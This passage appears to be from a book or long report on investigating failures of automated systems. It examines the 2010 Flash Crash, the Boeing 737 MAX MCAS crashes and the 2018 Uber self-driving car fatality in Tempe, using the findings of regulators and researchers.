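At *h* = 6, the program sells about twice as fast as it would to buyers who keep what they buy. Above *h* = 11.1, sales never level off and keep growing until the order is complete. Every program in the example does what its owner intended, and a tester who ran the selling program alone would not see the acceleration.

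The regulators found something similar in the real trading. In 14 seconds just before the pause, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The report called this a "hot potato" effect. Kyle (2014), an economist who had analysed the data for the CFTC, argued in his slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, that the effect had sped up the program's sales.

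### The regulators' account

The two agencies' staffs published a first report on 18 May and their full findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The evidence was hard to collect because trading took place in tiny fractions of a second, while the systems for gathering data from different markets were neither standardised nor fully automated, as the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explained. For the E-mini, the staffs had an audit trail that identified the account on each side of every trade. They also compiled statistics on the order books, interviewed traders, and based part of their report on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' study.

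Staff of the CFTC and SEC described two shortages of buyers. In E-mini futures, high-frequency traders, other intermediaries and arbitrage programs at first absorbed the selling. The high-frequency traders then began to sell what they had bought, and buy orders ran out. The second shortage was in individual shares, where many firms' programs had stopped automatically because prices were moving so sharply. The firms had to decide whether the data were reliable and how much risk they could bear, and some left the market altogether.

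The best evidence against the selling program came from an earlier sale, in which the same company sold a similar number of contracts partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell on that occasion, but about 20 minutes on 6 May. This suggests that the speed of the sale mattered more than its size. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012) reached a similar view. It compared the price falls in five crashes with those a model predicted from the amounts sold, and the 2010 fall was larger than predicted, though temporary.

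The regulators had said that the sale took place when volatility was high and liquidity was thinning, meaning that traders could no longer buy or sell much without moving the price. Later accounts left out much of this context. The Associated Press reported that officials had determined the crash "was caused when the trading firm executed a computerized selling program", though it added that the market was already under stress.

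### What five seconds did

CME's "stop logic" pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders threatens to move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then holds an auction to set a new price. After the pause on 6 May, the market reopened slightly higher and rose more than 40 points in three minutes, according to a CME Group speech. The regulators credited the pause with giving buyers time to return.

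Aldrich and colleagues were less sure. They rebuilt the E-mini's order book millisecond by millisecond and compared it with orders on Nasdaq, an electronic stock exchange, for SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Orders for SPY normally began to respond seven or eight milliseconds after the E-mini's price moved, and they continued to do so while prices fell. After the pause, they found no such response until about 2:55. For about three minutes SPY was priced above the E-mini, at times by five index points or more. Arbitrage should have closed this gap at once, but perhaps the firms that usually did the arbitrage had reached their own risk limits.

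Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of SPY trades had arrived later and later since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the reporting system began to mark these trades as late, and prices started to recover. Traders may have stayed away because they could not trust the data, and returned once they knew which prices were old. The researchers call this idea preliminary and tenuous. The pause and the new labels came so close together that evidence from one crash is not enough to separate their effects, and the pause may even have allowed the labels to catch up.

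### The exchange objects

On 1 October, the day after the findings appeared, CME Group (2010) defended the seller. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The program accounted for less than 5% of sales during the three and a half minutes of the steepest fall, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

The first two figures are less persuasive than they look because they compare the program with a total that included contracts passing back and forth between intermediaries. The number of contracts that someone finally had to hold matters more for the price. Kirilenko and colleagues classed traders who built up a large position over the day as "fundamental" buyers or sellers. Between 2:32 and the pause, these sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers bought. The program sold about 35,000 in the same period, which accounts for roughly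 the whole imbalance.

One would also expect a share below 5% from a program that followed the previous minute's volume. If trading doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is only 4.5% of the new.

The exchange's last figure is harder to rebut. The program kept selling by the same rule after the pause, and the market rose anyway. Its effect therefore depended on whether other traders were willing to buy, which its owner could not control and the rule did not take into account. This is consistent with the regulators' account, but not with a headline saying that one sell order caused the crash.

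CME had an interest in the answer because it ran the market where the trouble seemed to have started. In the same statement, it said that its markets had "functioned properly" all day, which is probably true of its equipment.

### Sixteen fast accounts

Many people suspected that high-frequency traders had caused the crash or withdrawn from the market during it. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with the exchange's record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which covered more than 15,000 accounts. They identified intermediaries as accounts that traded steadily but ended each day with a net position of no more than 5% of their volume, on average, and stayed close to that position throughout the day. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They based these groups only on trading in the three days before the crash, so an account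 that behaved unusually on 6 May stayed in its group.

The 16 accounts took part in about 34% of trading volume on the first three days and 29% on 6 May. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. The two groups could not have absorbed the imbalance of more than 30,000 contracts, and they did not try to. Other traders took most of it, many of them probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

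To find out whether the fast traders had changed their behaviour, the economists related each second's change in holdings to recent changes in price:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + β₀Δpₜ + β₁Δpₜ₋₁ + … + β₂₀Δpₜ₋₂₀ + εₜ.

Here y is the number of contracts the group held and p is the price. The β terms measure how the group's buying and selling moved with prices, up to 20 seconds back, and ε is the part the equation leaves unexplained. During the fall, only one of these 21 terms differed significantly for the high-frequency traders, while many did for the market makers.

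Just before the price rose, the fast traders made 58% of the purchases that used up the last contracts on offer at the old price, compared with 34% of all purchases of contracts on offer. Just before the price fell, they similarly sold to the last remaining buy orders. This was harmless on most days, but shortly before the pause on 6 May they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped significantly further.

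The statistical result is limited because the fall lasted only 808 seconds, so a real change might not have shown up, and because holdings and prices influence each other. *The Flash Crash*, an earlier version by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the volatility worse. The published article avoids causal claims in this part of the analysis. But if its finding is right, the same 16 accounts followed much the same patterns in Wednesday's orderly market as in Thursday's crash. Inspecting any one of their programs would probably not have revealed a fault.

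### Sarao's cancelled orders

The official account of the crash involved no crime until April 2015, almost five years later, when British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in west London. American authorities accused him of fraud, manipulation and spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. Fortune (2015) noted that this was the first time US regulators had alleged that manipulation played a part in the crash.

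According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), Sarao had asked in 2009 for changes to a standard trading program, including a "cancel if close function". The program placed several very large sell orders, usually at least three price levels above the lowest offer, and moved them whenever the market moved. Other traders could see the ten best price levels on each side, so they would see what looked like many people waiting to sell, and some would sell too.

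On 6 May Sarao ran this program continuously from 12:17 to 2:40. By the end it was offering 3,600 contracts, nearly equal to all the buy orders in the book combined. During those hours his orders made up 20 to 29% of the sell side, and the program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times. He also placed and quickly withdrew other large orders by hand until 2:45.

The CFTC (2015) announced that he had "contributed to" the market conditions that led to the crash, and its enforcement director, Aitan Goelman, said he did not think one individual had caused it.

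Aldrich and colleagues doubted even that much. Before the crash, the order book did contain an unusual surplus of sell orders at the deeper price levels where Sarao placed his. But across 34 trading days from 2010 and 2011, they found that such orders hardly affected prices. An extra 2,400 contracts at those levels was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the next five seconds. In the crash, the E-mini fell about 500 basis points. Even the small effect they found was statistically significant only if the sample included 6 May, when something else may have been driving prices down.

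The timing also does not fit the charge well. According to the CFTC, prices typically rebounded when Sarao switched his program off. On 6 May he switched it off at 2:40 p.m., and the market collapsed within minutes. Two days earlier he had turned it on 31 times without a crash.

This evidence does not rule out that Sarao influenced the crash. A regression over 34 mostly calm days measures an average effect, and a fragile market may react far more strongly. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can now rule out that some programs were searching the deeper levels of the order book for signs of trouble. In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. Neither offence requires that he contributed to the crash.

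The 2010 investigation had a fair chance of finding Sarao's manipulation but missed it. The manipulation was probably not a major cause of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues used data on completed trades, which did not include the orders Sarao cancelled. The regulators' reports did include statistics on the order book, but Aldrich and colleagues found that these did not accurately show the kind of imbalance the CFTC later accused him of creating. The exchange held the full record, and one of its officials had questioned some of his trades within weeks of the crash, according to WNYC's *Trader Charged in Connection with Market 'Flash Crash'*. The case eventually began with a whistleblower represented by Hagens Berman.

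CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating that both its own analysis and the regulators' had found that the futures market did not cause the crash. But the regulators' account began with a sale of futures.

### Whether there was a cause to find

The selling program meets the ATSB's test for a contributing factor, since without it there would have been almost no imbalance to absorb. Sarao's orders probably fail the test on the present evidence. The test is hard to apply to the high-frequency traders. Without them, there would have been less hot-potato trading but also fewer buyers in the first minutes, and nobody knows how other firms would have traded in their place.

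Each factor had also been present on other days when nothing went wrong. The mutual fund company had made an equally large sale before. On 9 August 2011 the E-mini market was under similar stress and handled more messages than on any previous day, but it did not crash. The behaviour emerged from the combination of factors, so searching for a single faulty program or guilty trader was unlikely to explain it.

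Investigators also could not recreate the combination the way engineers had recreated Ariane 5's failure on the ground. Doing so would require every trading program's code, its owner's holdings and risk limits, and the human traders' decisions on 6 May. Aldrich and colleagues lacked access even to the programs' specifications. The programs belonged to rival firms, whereas a single company ran the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

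They built a simulation instead, with two high-frequency traders and a third participant who represented everyone else. In the model, the risk of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders to traders with longer-term reasons to buy or sell. A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a crash, but other mechanisms might be enough too. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, suggest one. They think arbitrage between Chicago and New York broke down about a minute before the pause, which left the mutual fund company's program to sell to whoever remained in Chicago.

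These explanations can all be partly true. A court has to ask what Sarao did, but regulators who want to prevent another crash need to know why an ordinary hedge could do so much damage, and the joint report came closer to answering that than its headlines suggested. In June 2010, more than three months before the report's findings appeared, the SEC approved a rule that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. The rule applied whether the trigger was a badly designed selling program, a spoofer or something that nobody had identified. In October 2014, prices swung sharply in the same way in the US Treasury bond market, which the rule did not cover.

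## Boeing 737 MAX: software that did what it was specified to do

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, the same function in the flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor was giving it a false reading. The software calculated its commands as Boeing had designed it to. Boeing and the FAA understood the danger within about ten days of the first crash, but the 737 MAX stayed in service until the second.

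### What MCAS was for

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests showed that the engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing changed some of the aerodynamics and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

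MCAS could activate only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It moved the stabiliser if the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between left and right, and did not compare their readings.

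At first Boeing limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement and to high-speed conditions that airliners rarely meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. This history comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The new limit applied to each activation separately, so repeated activations could move the stabiliser by more than 2.5 degrees in total.

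Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, its refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the control column.

Some of Boeing's engineers had asked about these weaknesses. In December 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016 another wrongly assured a colleague that with faulty readings "MCAS shuts down immediately". That same month a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft (to set the stabiliser so that he did not have to keep pulling or pushing the control column). Engineers met about this and decided that false readings did not require a redesign, because other systems would also react to them.

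The House committee found these exchanges among some 600,000 pages of records, when it already knew which questions had mattered. Engineers on any large project probably ask many questions that lead nowhere. But somebody could have checked the software to find out whether MCAS shut down when it received a false reading.

The committee also argued that the dives violated Boeing's own design requirements for MCAS. If so, the software followed its detailed logic correctly, as Ariane 5's guidance units did when they shut down, but that logic did not meet the requirements.

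### Three flights with a false reading

Mechanics fitted a faulty angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. On the aircraft's next flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and continued throughout the flight. Once the flaps were retracted, MCAS began to push the nose down.

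After several of these movements, the captain turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings, but the entry in the defect log was incomplete and nobody corrected the fault, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety board.

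On 29 October 2018, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. The false reading was still there, and the crew countered the first two nose-down movements with the trim switches. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

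Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after lift-off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of the movement. He fully countered the second push, but the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew apparently used the cutout switches.

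The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the electric trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The recorder showed two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests somebody had turned the trim power back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

### The pilot as the safeguard

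Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It classed this hazard as "major" in normal flight, two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. FAA guidance allowed this assumption. Pilots were supposed to treat the event as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency for which they had a checklist, and to react within about four seconds.

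In a simulator, Boeing tested its assumption about how pilots would respond by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. On all three real flights, that reading also set off the stick shaker and warnings that the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts would affect pilots. None of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed.

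Boeing also had a warning from its own tests. In a simulator session in 2012, one pilot dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds with help from his colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". The session involved a demanding turn, so it does not show how often ordinary pilots would fail. But Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. When the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS, he did not know about the finding, or that MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

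After the first crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the "function and trained pilot are part of the system". Uber gave a similar role to the operator of its self-driving test car in Tempe, who was not watching the road when the car killed a pedestrian. The problem on the MAX was instead that most pilots had never heard of MCAS. Boeing had asked the FAA in March 2016 for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual, and an FAA official who did not know about that month's redesign of the system had agreed.

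### What Boeing and the FAA knew after Lion Air

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing warned airlines in a bulletin that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down movements, and told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser checklist. The FAA turned the bulletin into an emergency directive the next day, and named "possible impact with terrain" as a danger.

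Neither document mentioned MCAS. The FAA had removed the name from its draft, and later explained that an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive left pilots without an adequate understanding of MCAS. She thought its long list of symptoms would not help them diagnose the failure and that the directive should have required training. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for more information.

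Indonesia's investigators, the KNKT, quickly published a preliminary report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018), in November. The NTSB later drew on it for the difference between the two sensors' readings, the repeated trim movements and the events of the previous flight.

In December Boeing gave the FAA a review of how it had developed MCAS. Engineers had identified false data from a single sensor as a possible failure but had not analysed it in their assessment of single and multiple failures, which they finished before the redesign and did not repeat. They had also judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation. Boeing concluded that none of this had broken the rules.

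The FAA reached the same conclusion in a draft review dated 8 February 2019. It noted some questionable assumptions but found no violation. On 14 February its head of safety, Ali Bahrami, described the crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

Boeing was still resisting much extra training. On 30 January it proposed that pilots moving to the MAX should only have to read about MCAS, and wrote that the differences from the older 737 did not affect flight safety. The FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal, with simulator tests planned for 13 March. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed before that date, and the FAA grounded the MAX on the 13th.

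### Fifteen accidents over the fleet's life

In early December 2018, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never corrected MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal accidents over its life, even with the emergency directive in force. That was about one every two years for 30 years. The staff expected Boeing to have a correction ready by July 2019.

The estimate assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly. The predicted number of accidents is proportional to this share:

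accidents = flights on which MCAS activates by mistake × share of crews who fail.

If 15 accidents are 1% of mistaken activations, the FAA must have expected about 1,500 such activations. A simplified calculation gives the risk before July. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 accidents would mean about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The 387 aircraft in the fleet by March 2019 would fly about 226 aircraft-years in seven months.

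| Share of crews who fail | Accidents over the fleet's life | Expected accidents in seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 1.2 |

Under the FAA's assumption, the chance of another crash before the correction was only about one in 40, which may help explain why officials let the aircraft fly for a few more months despite seeing an alarming figure for the fleet's lifetime. If one crew in ten failed, the chance would be closer to one in five.

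The FAA had little evidence for its assumption that only 1 crew in 100 would fail. By December it knew of two flights on which a false reading had triggered MCAS, and one of them had crashed. If each crew had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one of two flights would be 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Two flights are a poor sample, especially as investigators looked at them because of the crash, and the directive had since given crews some warning, but the record still gave little support for the FAA's figure.

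The FAA never told the House committee which senior officials had seen the estimate. Bahrami said he did not know its details. He defended the decision to keep the plane flying by arguing that the cockpit's design relied on pilots to intervene. Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause of the accident. He then acknowledged in writing that the agency had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS, and had decided by the time of the directive that the permanent remedy was a design change.

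Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes. After the second, China, Britain, Australia and many other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft the next day, when Boeing showed officials that the two flights had followed similar paths and that wreckage from Ethiopia indicated that the flaps had been retracted, a condition for MCAS to activate.

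### A failure to act on what they knew

KNKT had published the essential facts by the end of November, so the main problem in the months between the crashes was a failure to act on them. The FAA saw that another false sensor reading could set off MCAS, a conclusion that did not depend on knowing why the sensor had failed, but it chose to rely on a checklist for a few months.

Investigation also failed, but largely inside Boeing and the FAA. Both reviewed whether Boeing had followed the rules, and both found that it had. The ATSB had looked beyond compliance when it investigated Qantas Flight 72. Boeing's ten-second simulator result might also have made the FAA doubt that 99 crews in 100 would cope, but Boeing apparently did not share it.

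Like the Therac-25's regulators, the FAA relied on interim instructions. Grounding an aircraft is expensive, and regulators rarely have a complete explanation a month after a crash. An interim instruction is a reasonable compromise if people can reliably follow it. This one depended on pilots recognising the emergency quickly, and the Lion Air crash had already given reason to doubt that they would.

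### What each inquiry could see

KNKT's final report, published in October 2019, covered the widest range of causes. It blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019). *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) counts nine contributing factors and describes Boeing as the catalyst, though the accident would not have happened without the others. Only KNKT traced the faulty replacement sensor and the incomplete log entry. Its investigators also found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected MCAS activations. They took much of the certification history from an NTSB specialist's report, which they included in their own.

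In September 2019, the NTSB examined the narrower question of whether Boeing's assumptions about pilots were sound. Its chairman stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. Only the NTSB examined in detail what the simulator tests had left out, but it did not ask why Boeing had chosen a single sensor.

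The FAA also set up an international panel of regulators and NASA experts, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function, as Reuters reported. Separate groups in the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so no group could easily see its full effect. The panel also found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots react.

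AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel found "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The panel was reviewing certification, so it did not try to reconstruct the crashes.

The House committee found the engineers' emails, the slow simulator response and the FAA's accident estimate because it could demand internal records and interview managers. It also found minutes from 2013 in which Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing trim system. They feared that presenting it as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact".

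Boeing replied that it had told regulators about the expanded version many times, and that FAA staff had watched it in flight tests. The committee accepted that some communications mentioned the change, but did not accept that Boeing had emphasized it enough. Democratic staff wrote the report. They were investigating Boeing and the FAA rather than the airlines, so they said less about maintenance and the crews.

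### The dispute over Ethiopian 302

Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau published its final report in December 2022. It blamed the crash on MCAS and suggested that recovery was impossible. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but objected to much of the rest of the report. According to FlightGlobal, it wanted the probable cause to acknowledge that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures.

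Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to the BEA, France's air accident investigator, to keep the work independent of the American manufacturer (AviationPros, *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*). The BEA, which read them in Paris, noted that the pilots barely discussed what was happening and did not reduce engine thrust. The aircraft therefore flew too fast, and the air pressing on its controls made them extremely hard to move by hand. In comments quoted in Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report*, the BEA concluded that the crew's "inadequate actions" had played a role even before MCAS first activated.

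The Ethiopian investigators gave the crew some attention. In a passage quoted in Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators*, they wrote that a very unusual situation "can lead to a total loss of understanding", and called the stick shaker a major disruption. But they did little to explain why these two pilots reacted as they did. The BEA wanted an analysis of the pilots' training and experience, and of how the airline taught its procedures. The Ethiopian investigators stopped at the software, much as others have stopped at human error, and probably missed lessons for airlines.

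The agencies also disagreed about the sensor. The Ethiopian report called it defective, while the NTSB (2023) thought a foreign object, probably a bird, had knocked off its vane. The Ethiopians had found no physical sign of a bird strike, and nobody had recovered the sensor, according to *U.S. safety experts dispute Ethiopia 737 MAX crash findings*. The two causes call for different remedies, but MCAS would have responded to the false reading the same way in either case.

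All sides had interests to protect. The Ethiopian bureau was part of the transport ministry, and the government owned the airline. The NTSB represented the country that had built and certified the aircraft. The BEA's support for the NTSB carries some weight because French officials had no obvious reason to shield Boeing, whose main competitor, Airbus, is partly based in France. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, also complained that Ethiopia had published the final version without letting her agency review it, which she called "unprecedented" (The Jakarta Post, *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report*, 2023).

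The NTSB's objection is consistent with its 2019 findings, because a crew may be able to recover an aircraft but still be unlikely to do so while a stick shaker and several warnings are going off. Under the ATSB's test, both MCAS and the crew's actions were probably contributing factors.

### Looking beyond the pilots

Together, the MAX inquiries went further than most of the earlier ones. They identified the software as a cause without finding a coding fault or a broken computer. They also treated the pilots' responses as something the designers had made predictions about and could have tested. This allowed the NTSB to look beyond the pilots' actions to earlier causes, which Leveson had found investigators reluctant to do. The NTSB compared what three crews did with what Boeing had expected, and the surviving crew's actions were as useful for this as those of the two crews that died.

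The remedies were broader too. Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, and only once for each false reading. Pilots can now override it with the control column. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the redesigned aircraft. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers of all other American airliners re-examine their assumptions about pilots, and to develop better ways of testing those assumptions.

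In 2002, a study by the FAA and the industry found that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make a mistake with a particular design. It recommended better ways to predict how people respond to failures. Boeing began testing MCAS in simulators ten years later, under guidance that still let it assume pilots would respond correctly.

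## The Uber crash in Tempe: a learned classifier taken as given

Seven months before the Lion Air crash, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber, like Boeing, relied on a person to step in when the software went wrong. Programmers had specified everything MCAS did, but part of Uber's system had almost certainly learned its task from examples. The NTSB investigated for 20 months and explained Uber's hand-written rules very well, but it said little about the learned part.

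### Labels, goals and paths

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system (ADS) it was still developing. The car drove itself at up to 45 miles per hour on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. One operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted where it would go.

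The prediction depended on the object's presumed goal and on its tracking history, the record of where it had been. The system normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, because it had not identified the object. It treated such an object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

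The system didn't assign pedestrians an explicit goal either, unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that someone would cross elsewhere, but only from the person's movement, and only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using its tracking history and treated it as newly detected.

### The last 5.6 seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 miles per hour. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, away from any crosswalk. The radar first detected her when she was about 350 feet ahead and had walked about 10 feet from the central median.

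| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
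| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around her to the right. This would have been sensible for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer steer around her and detected an emergency.

The system then did not respond to the emergency for one second. Uber called this pause "action suppression" and had added it because the system might often detect dangers that did not exist, and braking hard for each one would also be dangerous. The pause gave the system time to check whether the danger was real and the operator time to take over, but no alarm alerted her when it began.

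When the second was up, the system calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### What the rules did with a wrong label

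To estimate an object's speed, a system needs at least two positions and the times at which it recorded them:

speed = (x₂ − x₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁).

After each change of label, Uber's system used only one of Herzberg's recorded positions, so it could not calculate her speed and predicted that she would stay where she was.

Her actual movement was easy to extrapolate. The road was 51 feet wide, and the middle of the car's lane was about 40 feet from the median. If she walked steadily, she covered the last 30 of those feet in 5.6 seconds, at about 5.4 feet per second. Extending a straight line through two of her positions a second apart would have put her in front of the car when it arrived.

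The lost history was only part of the problem. At 3.9 seconds the system had kept the label "vehicle" long enough to have a little history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because vehicles in a lane usually do. The wrong label led the system to assign her the wrong goal, and changes of label removed the evidence that could have corrected it.

The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but a limit on how quickly braking could increase meant it took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. By a simplified calculation that ignores other delays, the car needed about 137 feet to stop from 44.6 miles per hour. It was about 160 feet away when the system first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. With a correct prediction at that point, the car could have stopped in time without exceeding any of the system's limits.

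At 1.2 seconds the car was about 73 feet away. If it had started braking at once under the same limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour. The one-second suppression therefore probably made less difference than the failure to predict her path. But she needed very little extra time to get clear. Police calculated that she had to walk only another 2.1 feet (Macrae, 2022, *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*). At her pace that would have taken about 0.4 seconds.

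Programmers almost certainly wrote the rules about goals, tracking history and suppression. The flaws in these rules are familiar design errors that an engineer could find by reading the code or the design documents. Uber corrected them after the crash by writing different rules. The revised system keeps an object's history when its label changes, allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brakes even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision.

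Peter Ladkin, the computer scientist who had taken part in the argument over Ariane 5, thought Uber should have found these errors much earlier. Shortly before the NTSB published its findings, he wrote that a decent hazard analysis would have exposed both the problem with the categories and the restarting of the trajectory. He was relying on a press account and wrongly believed that the system could not label a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but his point about the trajectory holds.

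### From the operator to the regulator

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time it was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that would have prevented the crash.

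The NTSB looked beyond the operator's mistake. It cited research showing that people are very poor at watching for failures in a machine that seldom fails, and asked what Uber had done about this. Until autumn 2017, each test car had carried two operators. Uber removed the second after giving the remaining operator a tablet that made it easier to record events but sometimes required her to look away from the road.

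Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. Nobody appears to have looked at this operator's videos before the crash. The Uber unit that ran the tests had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or manager whose only job was safety.

The NTSB also examined state and federal oversight. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars with an operator inside. NHTSA asked developers to submit safety assessments but did not require them or evaluate the ones it received. Sixteen developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require the assessments and evaluate them, and asked Arizona to review companies' safety plans before letting them test.

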